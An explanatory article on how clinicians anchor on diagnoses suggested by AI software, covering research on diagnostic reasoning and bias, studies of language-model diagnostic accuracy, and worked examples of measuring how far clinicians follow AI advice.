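# Anchoring on AI-suggested diagnoses, and how to reduce it

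## How doctors reach a diagnosis and where AI suggestions enter

Diagnosis means finding the condition that explains a patient's symptoms, examination and test results. Diagnostic decision support is software that suggests possible diagnoses. The rule-based programs of the 1980s matched findings against a coded store of diseases, whereas today's large language models process the case as ordinary text. Clinicians anchor on an AI-suggested diagnosis when they give it too much weight and adjust too little as further findings come in. Clinicians also make the opposite mistake, settling on a diagnosis and then passing over a correct suggestion from the software. Both mistakes stem from how clinicians reason even without software.

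### The first few hypotheses

In the early 1970s, research groups at Michigan State University and at McMaster University in Canada began studying how doctors and students diagnose. Their subjects interviewed standardised patients, who act out a case from a script. The Michigan State subjects thought aloud as they worked, while the McMaster subjects watched a videotape of the encounter afterwards and recalled what they had been thinking. According to *Research in clinical reasoning* (Norman, 2005), both groups reached the same general conclusion: clinicians form several diagnostic hypotheses within a few minutes, then spend the rest of the encounter gathering information to rule them in or out. *Medical Problem Solving* (Elstein, Shulman and Sprafka, 1978) describes the Michigan State work. *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning* (Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues,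 2022) summarises that work's finding more strongly, as one or very few hypotheses formed within the first few seconds.

Elstein and Schwarz (2002), in *Clinical problem solving and diagnostic decision making*, describe diagnosis in difficult cases as a search guided by hypotheses, in which doctors look for the findings each hypothesis predicts. A doctor who suspects pneumonia asks about fever and listens to the chest, while one who suspects a clot in the lung asks about recent surgery and looks at the calves. Doctors can hold only a few hypotheses in working memory at a time, so the early ones can crowd out others that are just as plausible. Kourtidis and colleagues cite evidence that family doctors may miss a cancer if they do not think of it early.

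This is mostly a sensible way to work. In the early studies, experts formed better hypotheses than novices, though not more of them or faster, and Norman reports that the accuracy of the early hypotheses strongly predicted the final conclusion. In easy cases, an experienced doctor recognises the pattern and may not need to test hypotheses explicitly. But success on one case correlated only weakly with success on the next (typically 0.1 to 0.3), because it depended more on knowledge of the particular disease than on any general method. Even a good doctor will therefore meet cases where the early hypotheses are poor, and outside suggestions can help most in those cases. In *Predictive ability of an early diagnostic guess*, a study of chest pain in primary care, 51% of the guesses that doctors made in the first minutes matched the diagnosis that stood twelve months later.

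### One patient, five terms

Suppose a 60-year-old man arrives at an emergency department with sudden, severe chest pain, and the ambulance crew hands him over as a probable heart attack. He actually has an aortic dissection, a tear in the inner wall of the main artery from the heart. Blood-thinning drugs that help in a heart attack can make a dissection much worse. Awanzo and Thompson (2025) use the same mistake as their example of anchoring in *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care*. The man's differential diagnosis is the list of conditions that could explain his findings, usually in order of likelihood. It should include heart attack, dissection and probably a clot in the lung.

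The doctor anchors if "heart attack" keeps more weight than the evidence allows. Bayes's theorem, the rule of probability for revising a belief, shows how much weight the evidence allows. The odds on a disease after a finding equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as probable the finding is with that disease as with the alternative. Suppose, using invented figures, that only two diagnoses are possible and the odds are 9 to 1 on heart attack over dissection. The doctor then measures a much lower blood pressure in one arm than in the other, a finding that is 18 times as probable in a dissection. The odds should shift to 2 to 1 in favour of dissection, which raises its probability from 10% to about 67%. A doctor who raises it only to 30% has responded to the finding but has still anchored. Elstein and Schwarz likewise define the error as too small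 a shift from a starting point. They also cite research in which clinicians gave later information more weight than earlier information.

Confirmation bias affects which evidence a doctor looks for and how the doctor interprets it. Our doctor asks about smoking and family heart disease but never asks whether the pain moved to the back, and takes an inconclusive blood test as support for a heart attack. Premature closure is accepting a diagnosis before checking the reasonable alternatives. Our doctor does this too, and so never orders the scan that would show the tear.

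Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. Suppose that instead of the ambulance crew suggesting a heart attack, a program analyzes the triage note and lists heart attack first. A doctor who relies on that list without checking may accept a wrong diagnosis, or may fail to consider dissection if the program leaves it out.

These errors tend to occur together in real cases, and their published definitions overlap. *The Role of Clinical Reasoning in Diagnostic Excellence*, a teaching primer from CODEX at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), defines premature closure as treating a working diagnosis as final. Awanzo and Thompson list anchoring on early perceptions as one way it happens. But the errors can also occur separately, and a designer needs to know which one is present. A doctor can anchor on heart attack and order the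 scan anyway, which rescues the patient. A doctor can also anchor on heart attack and dismiss a program that correctly lists dissection. That doctor has no automation bias, and a warning against trusting computers would make matters worse.

### How often diagnosis goes wrong

Estimates of diagnostic error vary with the setting and how errors are counted. Marx, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, reviewed the records of 347 adults admitted to internal medicine at five Swiss hospitals in 2022. They found at least one diagnostic error in 52 patients (15%) and judged that the error had harmed 43 of them. The earlier studies they cite found error rates of 5–13% for outpatients and 5–23% for inpatients. OECD's *The economics of diagnostic safety* gives a similar figure, up to 15% of diagnoses.

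The Swiss reviewers also recorded that in 40 of the 52 patients the doctors had considered the correct diagnosis late or not at all, and in 26 they had put too much weight on a competing one. One patient arrived with fever and a red, swollen, blistered leg. The doctors diagnosed erysipelas, a skin infection, and began antibiotics. They also worried about a clot in the lung, and when the patient's blood pressure fell overnight they attributed this to a clot. By morning the patient needed emergency surgery for necrotising fasciitis, an infection that destroys tissue beneath the skin.

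*Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (Graber and colleagues, 2005), the best-known attempt to apportion the causes of diagnostic error, examined 100 cases drawn from autopsies, quality reviews and voluntary reports. The team reviewed the records and interviewed the doctors where they could. Cognitive factors contributed to 74% of the cases and system factors, such as poor communication or inefficient processes, to 65%, with nearly half the cases involving both. The 74% includes cognitive faults of every kind, such as faulty perception, not just premature closure or bias. Premature closure was the most common cause, while lack of knowledge was uncommon. On average, the team found almost six contributing factors per case.

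Such attributions deserve some caution because the reviewer already knows how the case ended. Stopping at the first plausible diagnosis looks like premature closure when the diagnosis is wrong, but efficient when it is right. Reviewing only errors cannot show how often stopping early turns out well. Even with a standard instrument, the two reviewers in Marx and colleagues' study independently agreed on an error in only 18 patients, and most of the other errors emerged from discussion with senior colleagues. Elstein and Schwarz concluded in 2002 that nobody had established how common these reasoning errors are, and that expert reasoning is very likely right in most cases. Experiments such as *Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis* avoid the hindsight problem by giving participants the wrong diagnosis in advance.

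### Where a suggestion can enter

Software can suggest a diagnosis before the clinician takes the history, using little more than the patient's age, sex, risk factors and main complaint. Kostopoulou and colleagues built such a tool for family doctors. It listed possible diagnoses at the start of the consultation, so that doctors would see them before they began to test their own hypotheses. Kourtidis and colleagues report that the tool raised diagnostic accuracy in three studies, one of which used actors as patients.

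An AI suggestion that comes after the history and examination can draw on much more information, but by then the clinician already favours a diagnosis, even if they haven't stated it. In a third arrangement, the clinician records a diagnosis before seeing the AI's suggestion, so the software acts as a second reader. Designers call this workflow clinician-first and its opposite AI-first. Recording a diagnosis first preserves an independent judgement to compare with the AI's suggestion. It may also make the clinician less willing to revise that judgement, since clinicians can quickly become committed to a hypothesis.

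Finally, the software can offer suggestions only when the clinician asks. This interrupts least, but a doctor who is confident in a wrong diagnosis has little reason to ask. In experiments by Kourtidis and colleagues, doctors who were more confident in their initial diagnosis then sought less information and changed their minds less often.

The order of steps on the screen can differ from the order in which a clinician thinks through a case. *Insights into emergency physicians' minds* draws on interviews with 15 expert emergency physicians, who talked through video recordings of their own cases. Almost all of them had formed hypotheses from limited information before they met the patient. An AI suggestion shown at the start of the visit may therefore come after the physician already has a diagnosis in mind. But if the triage note includes the AI's output, the physician sees it before assessing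 the patient, even in a workflow meant to put the physician's judgment first.

### How well current models diagnose

This matters because AI suggestions are now good, whereas those from earlier generations of software were often poor. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science* in April 2026, compared OpenAI's o1 model with two experienced internal medicine physicians on 76 real cases from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The model and the physicians were given the written record as it stood at three moments, and each could list up to five diagnoses. Two other physicians scored the lists without knowing which came from the model, and for the great majority they said they could not tell. The table gives the share of cases in which the list contained the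 exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

| Moment in the visit | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency physician's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model's lead over the better physician was about 12 points at triage and under 3 points at admission. So the software can add the most at triage, when clinicians are forming their own hypotheses. But its list at triage misses the diagnosis in a third of cases, and clinicians have the least information then to notice the omission.

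On 143 published teaching cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which are hard by design, an early version of the model included the correct diagnosis in its list in 78% of cases but put it first in only 52%.

In the emergency comparison, the model and the physicians worked from text alone, without seeing the patient, and the study covered only one hospital. The two scorers gave the same score only 54% of the time, before adjusting for chance agreement. OpenAI has since replaced o1, and Brodeur and colleagues expect newer models to do as well or better, so the accuracy figures probably understate what buyers can now get. A larger limitation is that no clinician in the study used the model's advice. This matters because in an earlier randomised trial, access to a more accurate model barely improved doctors' answers. The trial, reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic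 Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), gave half of its 50 physicians access to GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. Their median score on the test cases was 76%, against 74% for colleagues with conventional resources, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

### What a designer has to decide

Whether a good model leads to good diagnoses therefore depends heavily on the workflow around it. A designer needs to know how strongly an early suggestion influences clinicians, how to measure that influence, what harm wrong suggestions do, and when a list broadens or narrows a clinician's thinking. The screen can show one answer, a ranked list, reasons, or a level of confidence, and the suggestion can appear at once, after a wait, or only on request. Either the clinician or the AI can give a diagnosis first. If the clinician does, the designer must decide whether to give the model that diagnosis before it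 generates its own, because doing so may bias the model's answer towards the clinician's. The workflow can require the clinician to name an alternative before accepting an answer, and the hospital can teach its staff about bias. Someone has to test the chosen combination with wrong suggestions as well as right ones before it is used with patients, and keep checking it afterwards.

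## Why an early suggestion pulls a diagnosis towards it

An early suggestion can pull a clinician's diagnosis towards it for different reasons, and each calls for a different remedy. Some clinicians may stop reading carefully once they see a diagnosis, and showing them the suggestion later might help. Others may read everything but not know which findings separate the suggested disease from a similar one. A list of those findings might help them a lot more than a delay, which would do little. The suggestion may also be good evidence, in which case a clinician should move towards it and will sometimes be wrong as a result. Researchers have argued for each of these explanations, mostly from experiments in which the suggestion came from a colleague or a detail in the patient's history, not from an AI.

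### Experts disagree about which bias a case shows

Reviewing past errors can help explain why a diagnosis went wrong, but the biases named depend heavily on who does the review. In *A Cognitive Autopsy Approach Towards Explaining Diagnostic Failure*, reviewers examined 30 emergency cases and named 25 different biases, typically five or six per case. They named anchoring most often, 16 times.

Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017), in *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, asked 37 physicians to read eight cases and pick out the biases in each from a list. The physicians were recruited from the Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine, so they probably knew the listed biases better than most doctors do, but they hardly agreed on whether a given bias was present. Their agreement was between 0 and 0.044 on the kappa scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.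 They also found more biases when a case's ending implied a wrong diagnosis, an average of 3.45 per case against 1.75 when it implied a correct one. A hospital that reviews its AI-related errors and labels most of them "anchoring" has therefore learned little about what to change.

### A distracting finding, early or late

Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, induced diagnostic errors in an experiment and timed the students who made them. The 58 participants were fourth-year medical students in the United Arab Emirates. Each diagnosed 12 vignettes, or written cases, based on real patients with confirmed diagnoses.

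Every vignette came in three versions, with a distracting finding at the beginning, at the end or not at all. A distracting finding is a detail that strongly suggests a disease the patient does not have. In one vignette, a 45-year-old lawyer with pain in the upper abdomen has cirrhosis, a scarring of the liver. His heavy drinking and the irregular surface of his liver fit that diagnosis. The distracting finding is his operation for prostate cancer five years ago, and a student who answers that the cancer has come back has been misled by it. Each student saw four cases in each version, with no case repeated. The history, the examination and the laboratory results appeared on separate screens, and the software recorded the time spent on each.

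The timing was meant to distinguish between two explanations. Students should read the rest of the case faster if the distracting finding leads them to settle on a diagnosis prematurely, and more slowly if it leads them to weigh two competing diagnoses.

| | No distracting finding | At the beginning | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic accuracy (0 to 1) | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Share of answers that followed the distraction | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
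| Reading time (seconds per word) | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.46 |

The distracting finding lowered accuracy wherever it appeared in the case, and it more than doubled the share of answers that matched the diagnosis it suggested. Students read significantly faster than normal only when it came at the beginning, and then by a small margin of about eight seconds on a 150-word case. Al Essa and colleagues interpret the faster reading as premature closure, and they believe theirs is the first study to measure premature closure directly.

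The evidence that early distracting information does more harm than late information is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Neither accuracy nor the share of answers that followed the distraction differed significantly between the early and late versions. The average reading time for the late version was halfway between those for the early version and the version with no distraction. If the difference between the late version and the one with no distraction is too small to count, the equal difference between early and late probably is too.

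The researchers also told the students to imagine a busy emergency room, to work as quickly as possible and to remember that first impressions are often correct. Al Essa and colleagues acknowledge that these instructions may have exaggerated the effect, and that the students may have kept reading, but only to confirm what they already believed. An accuracy of 0.27 without any distraction means the students did not know these diseases well, which matters for the knowledge account below.

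### The bias account: clinicians read later findings to fit

According to the bias account, an early suggestion pulls a diagnosis towards it through premature closure and confirmation bias. The best support for this account comes from experiments using clinical findings that should not affect the diagnosis.

In *Information distortion in physicians' diagnostic judgments* (2012), 102 physicians read three cases, each with two competing diagnoses and opening information that favoured one of them. They then rated a series of findings that favoured neither. To give an unbiased baseline, a control group of 36 physicians rated the same findings in random order, outside the cases. Compared with the control group, the physicians who had read the opening information saw the neutral findings as supporting the diagnosis they already favoured. The stronger their belief in that diagnosis, the more they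 did this. In the third case, they then read findings that contradicted the opening information, but 56% of those who had leaned towards the suggested diagnosis stayed with it. Physicians with more than ten years in practice distorted the findings less.

In an earlier study of an ambiguous case, *Information search and information distortion in the diagnosis of an ambiguous presentation* (2009), physicians who thought the patient had pulled a muscle discounted important findings, while physicians who suspected the heart took the same findings as evidence of heart trouble. Most of them felt fairly or very certain.

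Clinicians also respond to prompts that carry almost no information. In *Internal Medicine residents use heuristics to estimate disease probability*, Phang, Ravani and colleagues (2015) gave 55 residents (doctors in specialist training) 90 seconds to estimate the probability of a disease in each of four cases. Before one case, some residents rated their agreement with the statement that over 95% of young women with marked weight loss have an overactive thyroid. Others rated a statement that put the figure below 0.000001%. Across the two cases that opened with such absurd statements, the high figure doubled the odds that residents gave to the disease. In the other two cases, adding typical but uninformative findings, such as obesity in suspected Cushing's syndrome (a rare hormone disorder), nearly tripled the odds. Neither the statements nor the added findings should have changed the residents'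 estimates, though residents might have done better with more time.

### The knowledge account: clinicians do not know what separates the diseases

Al Essa and colleagues trace premature closure to the confidence a doctor places in a wrong early hypothesis, and say doctors are open to such hypotheses when they lack the relevant knowledge. Doctors need to know the discriminating features, which are findings that are common in one disease and rare in another that looks like it. A doctor who knows that an irregular liver and small red spider-shaped blood vessels on the chest point to cirrhosis is less likely to blame the illness on an old prostate cancer.

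*'Immunising' physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning* (Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues, 2020) reports the strongest test of this idea. Availability bias is the tendency to favour a diagnosis because it comes easily to mind, for instance after a recent similar case. The researchers randomly assigned 91 Brazilian medical residents to practise on either diseases that cause jaundice or diseases that cause chronic diarrhoea. For each case, the residents listed the findings for and against several diagnoses, marked the findings that distinguished the diagnoses from one another, and compared their answers with a table made by experts.

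A week later, the researchers showed the residents a case of hepatitis or of inflammatory bowel disease, then asked them to diagnose new cases that looked similar but had other causes. Residents who had practised on the relevant group scored 0.40, against 0.24 for the others. The practice exercise took two hours and did not mention bias. By contrast, in most trials, teaching clinicians about bias has not reduced errors.

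Practice clearly helped only on cases that followed a misleading example. On the other cases, residents who had practised on that group of diseases scored 0.41, compared with 0.36 for those who had not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Better knowledge of a disease should improve its diagnosis with or without a misleading example, but the experiment was too small to rule out a modest general improvement.

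In *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias*, Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues (2020) tested what 62 Dutch residents already knew about which findings go with which disease, and split them by score into two equal groups. On four cases that resembled one they had just seen, the residents who knew more wrongly gave the earlier case's diagnosis 0.35 times on average, against 0.97 times for those who knew less. The two groups had similar experience and spent the same time on the cases. Both spent slightly longer on these cases than on others, the opposite of what Al Essa and colleagues found in their hurried students.

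An eye-tracking experiment comes closest to what a clinician faces with an AI suggestion on the screen. Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2024), in *Selective processing of clinical information related to correct and incorrect diagnoses*, showed 19 residents 12 written cases, each with a provisional diagnosis presented as a colleague's, which was correct in half the cases. Residents reached the right diagnosis in 57% of the cases with a correct suggestion and 20% of those with a wrong one. Every case included a suggestion, so we can't tell how much of that gap came from correct suggestions helping and how much from wrong ones doing harm.

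Eye tracking showed that residents who received a wrong suggestion and made a mistake looked at the findings for the correct diagnosis for an average of 3.9 seconds, about as long as residents who received a correct suggestion. So they saw the contrary evidence but failed to use it. The few who overcame a wrong suggestion looked at these findings for longer, 6.3 seconds. Staal and colleagues think these residents probably knew what to look for, though the extra time may itself have led them to the answer. Residents' confidence averaged between 64% and 67% whether they were right or wrong, so it would not have helped anyone spot a mistake.

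Seniority does not seem to protect clinicians from anchoring the way specific knowledge does. In *Expertise and Anchoring Bias in Medical Decision Making*, Liaw, Welsh and colleagues gave 124 people, from medical students to practising physicians, scenarios that included a value from someone else's earlier assessment. Participants anchored on that value, and the size of the effect did not vary significantly with level of training.

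*Bias Sensitivity in Diagnostic Decision-Making* (Schmidt, Rotgans and Mamede, 2024) includes the results of an earlier experiment with distracting findings, and they support the same conclusion. The 72 residents in that experiment scored 0.54 without a distracting finding, twice as high as the students in the Emirates. Their score fell by 0.15 when the finding came at the beginning and by 0.10 when it came at the end, almost exactly as much as the students' scores did. The comparison is rough because the students' scores had less room to fall. Still, a buyer should not assume that senior staff will be safe from a wrong suggestion about a disease they seldom see.

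### The Bayesian account: moving towards the suggestion can be correct

Norman (2026), in *The stories the data can tell*, a commentary on the experiment by Al Essa and colleagues, offers an explanation they had not considered. The student does not know, as the researchers do, that a finding is a distraction, and so treats it as one more fact about the patient. A good diagnostician should change a diagnosis in the light of a new fact. *Clarifying the muddle*, a 2026 paper on the classification of biases, defines a cognitive bias as a systematic departure from optimal reasoning, so by that definition a move towards the wrong diagnosis is not a bias if an optimal reasoner would also make it.

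In another vignette from this line of research, a patient has stomach cancer, but the distracting version adds that he smokes, has long taken anti-inflammatory painkillers and has a father who had a stomach ulcer. Those details do make an ulcer more likely. Suppose, with invented figures, that cancer and an ulcer are the only possibilities and are equally likely at first. The patient's symptoms and tests are three times as probable with cancer as with an ulcer, while the added history is six times as probable with an ulcer as with cancer.

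- Without the added history, the odds are 3 to 1 in favour of cancer, a probability of 75%.
- With the added history first, the odds go from 1:1 to 1:6, and then, after the symptoms and tests, to 3:6.
- With the added history last, the odds go from 1:1 to 3:1, and then to 3:6.

Either way, the probability of cancer falls to 33%, and a flawless reasoner would answer "ulcer". That answer is wrong for this patient but would be right for two out of three patients with the same findings. The experiment includes only patients for whom the likelier answer is wrong, because its designers chose cases in which the added detail misleads. Norman reports using an AI to model a Bayesian diagnosis of the cirrhosis case. As expected, the distracting finding made the wrong diagnosis more probable.

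This explains much of what Al Essa and colleagues found, including the drop in accuracy and the rise in answers that agreed with the distraction. It does not explain any effect of order, since multiplication gives the same result in any order. Norman concedes this and notes that the difference between early and late distractions was small. The faster reading is harder to explain. A rational doctor who is already nearly certain may have good reason to stop early, but students who were right 11% of the time had no good reason to be nearly certain.

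Norman's argument shows that a clinician should move some way towards a suggested diagnosis, but not how far. Showing that the students moved by the correct amount would require realistic likelihood ratios for every finding in all 12 vignettes. The argument also cannot explain why there are physicians who treat neutral findings as support, or residents who respond to an absurd statistic.

### A label at triage in real emergency departments

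Vignettes cannot show whether any of this happens with real patients. *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making* (Ly, Shekelle and Song, 2023) looked for it in the records of 108,019 visits to US Department of Veterans Affairs emergency departments by patients with heart failure who were short of breath. Heart failure can cause breathlessness, but so can a pulmonary embolism, a potentially fatal clot in the lung. Before the doctor sees the patient, a triage nurse enters the reason for the visit, and in 4.1% of visits that entry mentioned heart failure.

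The researchers compared visits to the same doctor and adjusted for the patients' age, other illnesses and several risk factors for a clot.

| | Heart failure mentioned | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Tested for pulmonary embolism | 8.8% | 13.4% |
| Average time to that test, if done | 90 minutes | 75 minutes |
| Blood test for heart failure | 78.0% | 71.1% |
| Embolism diagnosed in the emergency department | 0.08% | 0.23% |
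| Embolism diagnosed within 30 days, including in the department | 1.2% | 1.1% |

The last row bears on Norman's argument. Patients with the nurse's entry turned out to have an embolism about as often as those without it, so doctors apparently couldn't justify testing them less on the grounds of lower risk. Doctors also took longer to find the clots in these patients.

The 30-day figures are too imprecise to rule out a real difference in risk. The risk could have been up to about a fifth lower when the entry mentioned heart failure, though testing fell by a third. The figures for diagnosis in the department are based on very few patients. The unadjusted rate of 0.05% in about 4,400 visits amounts to about two people.

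The doctors may also have been responding to something other than the entry. A patient who tells the nurse "it's my heart failure again" probably tells the doctor the same thing, and the doctor may see swollen legs that the researchers could not find in the data. In *Anchoring to a Diagnosis?* (2023), a reply to critics, Ly and Song agree that earlier research on anchoring had used numbers rather than diagnoses, and that controlled experiments would be useful. They suggest giving doctors the patient's symptoms at triage instead of a diagnosis, whereas an AI that writes a probable diagnosis into the triage note does the opposite.

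### What each account predicts for a suggestion from an AI

If the bias account is right, the timing of the AI's suggestion should matter a great deal. Clinicians who see the AI's diagnosis first should read the rest of the record less thoroughly and take neutral findings as support for it. This effect should grow with their confidence in the diagnosis, and some of it should remain even when they know the software is unreliable. Kourtidis and colleagues found part of this pattern in family doctors, who thought uninformative findings supported their first diagnosis more strongly when they were more certain of it. On the bias account, showing the suggestion later, or requiring a check before the clinician accepts it, should reduce the harm.

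If the knowledge account is right, timing will matter less than how well the clinician knows the disease. The same doctor would resist a wrong suggestion about a familiar disease and accept one about an unfamiliar disease. That would be a problem, because clinicians most want help with the diseases they know least. The software should help most by showing which findings would separate the leading diagnoses. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, draws the same conclusion but reports that none of the studies it identified had tested it directly.

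On the Bayesian account, an AI's suggestion is evidence, and its weight depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose the software ranks a disease first in 60% of patients who have it and in 10% of patients who have the main alternative. Its suggestion then has a likelihood ratio of 6, and a clinician who starts at even odds should move to 6 to 1, or 86%. About one in seven of these patients will have the alternative, and a clinician who follows the software will misdiagnose them without having reasoned badly. On this account, the remedy for misplaced trust is accurate information about the software's performance, and it should make no difference whether the clinician sees the suggestion before or after the other evidence.

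That calculation is right only if the suggestion adds something to what the clinician already knows. It often adds less than it seems to, because the software draws on the same record. A doctor who leans towards an ulcer because of the painkillers, and becomes more certain when the AI ranks ulcer first for the same reason, has counted the painkillers twice.

Schmidt and colleagues tested GPT-4 on the vignettes that had misled the 72 residents. Its accuracy fell from 0.58 to 0.25 when the distracting finding came at the beginning and to 0.34 when it came at the end, a larger drop than the residents'. Newer models may resist such findings better. In other experiments, residents did worse after seeing a look-alike case, while GPT-4 did not. An AI's agreement is therefore more useful when the clinician is likely to be misled by something outside the record, such as a memorable patient last week,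 than by a distracting finding in it.

Researchers could separate the three accounts in a trial. They would show the same wrong AI suggestion early to some clinicians and late to others, give different clinicians different information about the software's accuracy, and test beforehand how well each clinician could distinguish the diseases involved.

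## Measuring how far clinicians follow the machine

To compare those explanations or judge any workflow, researchers need to measure how far clinicians follow the AI. They have counted how often the clinician and the AI end up agreeing and how often the clinician changes an answer, and they have measured how far a numerical estimate moves. The same behaviour can look like heavy reliance on one measure and light reliance on another.

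### Agreement and switches

The agreement rate is the share of final answers that match the AI's. It is easy to collect, but it counts a doctor who would have diagnosed pneumonia anyway the same as one who switched to pneumonia because the AI suggested it. It is also a poor measure of accuracy. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right in two thirds of cases and people who follow it two thirds of the time. If each case has only two possible answers, people who override the AI only when it is wrong get every case right, while people who override it only when it is right get a third right.

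The other measures require the clinician to give an answer before seeing the AI's. The switch rate is how often the clinician then switches to the AI's answer. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calculates it as a share of the cases in which the person and the AI initially disagreed. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, describes it as a share of all decisions, which gives a smaller number for the same behaviour.

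Clinicians make a helpful switch when they change a wrong first answer to a correct one after seeing the AI's answer, and a harmful switch when they change a correct first answer to a wrong one. Older papers call a harmful switch a negative consultation. Researchers often report each kind of switch as a share of the cases where it could have happened. Relative AI reliance is how often clinicians adopt the AI's answer when only the AI was right, and relative self-reliance is how often they keep their first answer when only they were right. A clinician who scores high on both can tell good advice from bad.

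### One hundred cases worked through

Suppose a clinician diagnoses 100 patients, sees the AI's diagnosis for each, and may then change their own. The clinician's first diagnosis is right in 75 cases and the AI's in 85. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that when both are wrong they give the same wrong diagnosis, and that the clinician changes only to the AI's answer.

| Who is right at first | Cases | Clinician switches | Clinician keeps first answer | Correct at the end |
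|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 66 | 0 | 66 | 66 |
| Only the clinician | 9 | 3 (harmful) | 6 | 6 |
| Only the AI | 19 | 12 (helpful) | 7 | 12 |
| Neither | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 15 | 85 | 84 |

The clinician improves from 75 correct diagnoses to 84. The measures describe this behaviour as follows.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 87 of 100 final answers | 87% |
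| Switch rate, all cases | 15 of 100 | 15% |
| Switch rate, initial disagreements | 15 of 28 | 54% |
| Relative AI reliance | 12 of 19 | 63% |
| Relative self-reliance | 6 of 9 | 67% |
| Harmful switches, all cases | 3 of 100 | 3% |
| Harmful switches, first answers that were correct | 3 of 75 | 4% |
| Harmful switches, cases where only the clinician was right | 3 of 9 | 33% |

The 87% agreement rate overstates how far the clinician follows the AI, because the two already agreed in 72 cases before the clinician saw the AI's answer. The rate of harmful switches can correctly be reported as either 3% or 33%. A hospital can use the 3% to see how many patients the switches affect, and the 33% to see how the clinician responds to bad advice.

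Published studies vary in the same way. Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, asked five junior specialists to diagnose 82 difficult endocrinology cases before and after reading a language model's output. The specialists corrected between 35% and 47% of their wrong first answers. This range is low partly because the denominator includes cases in which the model was also wrong and could not have helped. By the same measure, the clinician in the example corrected 12 of 25 wrong first answers, or 48%, whereas their relative AI reliance was 63%. All five specialists gained more correct diagnoses than they lost after reading the output, and 48% to 56% of their final leading diagnoses were correct. The model alone scored 57%, so each specialist would have scored higher by copying its answers.

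### When less following means more errors

A hospital worried about anchoring might introduce a warning or a delay that makes clinicians less willing to switch. Suppose this halves both kinds of switch in the 100 cases, to an average of 6 helpful and 1.5 harmful. The clinician then gets 75 + 6 − 1.5 = 79.5 diagnoses right instead of 84. The drop in harmful switches could be reported as a success, but total errors have risen from 16 to 20.5.

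Cutting helpful and harmful switches in the same proportion adds errors if helpful switches are more common, and removes errors if harmful ones are. The number of each depends on how often the opportunity arises and how often the clinician takes it. In the example, only the AI is right in 19 cases and only the clinician is right in 9. Following the AI would therefore do more harm than good only if the clinician followed wrong advice more than 19/9, or about 2.1, times as readily as right advice. A clinician who follows both equally readily gains whenever the AI is the more accurate of the two.

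Suppose a better diagnostician, who starts with 85 correct diagnoses, uses the same AI. In 19 cases only the doctor is right, and in 9 only the AI is. If the doctor adopts 63% of the good advice and 33% of the bad, as before, there are 5.7 helpful switches and 6.3 harmful ones, so the doctor finishes slightly worse, at 84.4. Halving both kinds of switch would help this doctor a little. A remedy for anchoring that protects a specialist could therefore harm a trainee who uses the same software.

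A remedy can also reduce harmful switches more than helpful ones, as its designer would hope. In the original example, halving the 3 harmful switches would prevent 1.5 wrong diagnoses. The remedy would still be worthwhile if it also prevented fewer than 1.5 of the 12 helpful switches, or one in eight. These calculations assume that all errors are equally serious. If the average harmful switch did more than four times as much damage as the average helpful switch prevented, the 3 harmful switches would outweigh the 12 helpful ones.

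*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), a study of radiography readers, provides data for applying the rule. Accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points after AI feedback when the AI was right, and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. If those effects stayed constant, the readers' overall accuracy would improve with any AI that was right more than about 26% of the time. The students among them gained 13.0 points and lost 9.6, so for them the AI would have to be right more than about 42% of the time. These are net changes, so they don't show how many readers switched from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

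A fair judgement of the clinician also needs a realistic standard. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) compares people with the best result possible from combining their own prediction with the AI's. Someone who always knew which of the two was right would get 94 of the 100 cases right. But for someone who knows only the two answers and their track records, the best rule is to side with the AI in every disagreement, which gives 85, just one more than the clinician's 84. To beat 85, the clinician must know something about the individual case, such as a finding the AI missed, or at least know when to feel unsure.

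### Weight of advice

Switches suit named diagnoses, where an answer either changes or does not. Many clinical judgements are numbers, such as the probability of a clot in the lung, and a doctor can move part of the way towards the AI's figure. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that, of the usual measures, only weight of advice extends to numerical estimates. It is the share of the distance between the first estimate and the advice that the final estimate covers:

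weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

Suppose a doctor first puts the probability of a clot at 30%, the AI estimates 50%, and the doctor settles on 42%. The weight is (42 − 30) / (50 − 30) = 12/20 = 0.6. A weight of 0 means the doctor ignored the advice, and 1 means the doctor adopted it completely.

The formula divides by zero when the first estimate equals the advice, and it becomes erratic when the two are close. If the doctor first estimates 49%, the AI suggests 50% and the doctor then changes to 52%, the weight is 3, although the estimate has hardly moved. A doctor who moves away from the advice gets a negative weight. Researchers often replace values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1, which makes the average easier to handle but hides these responses.

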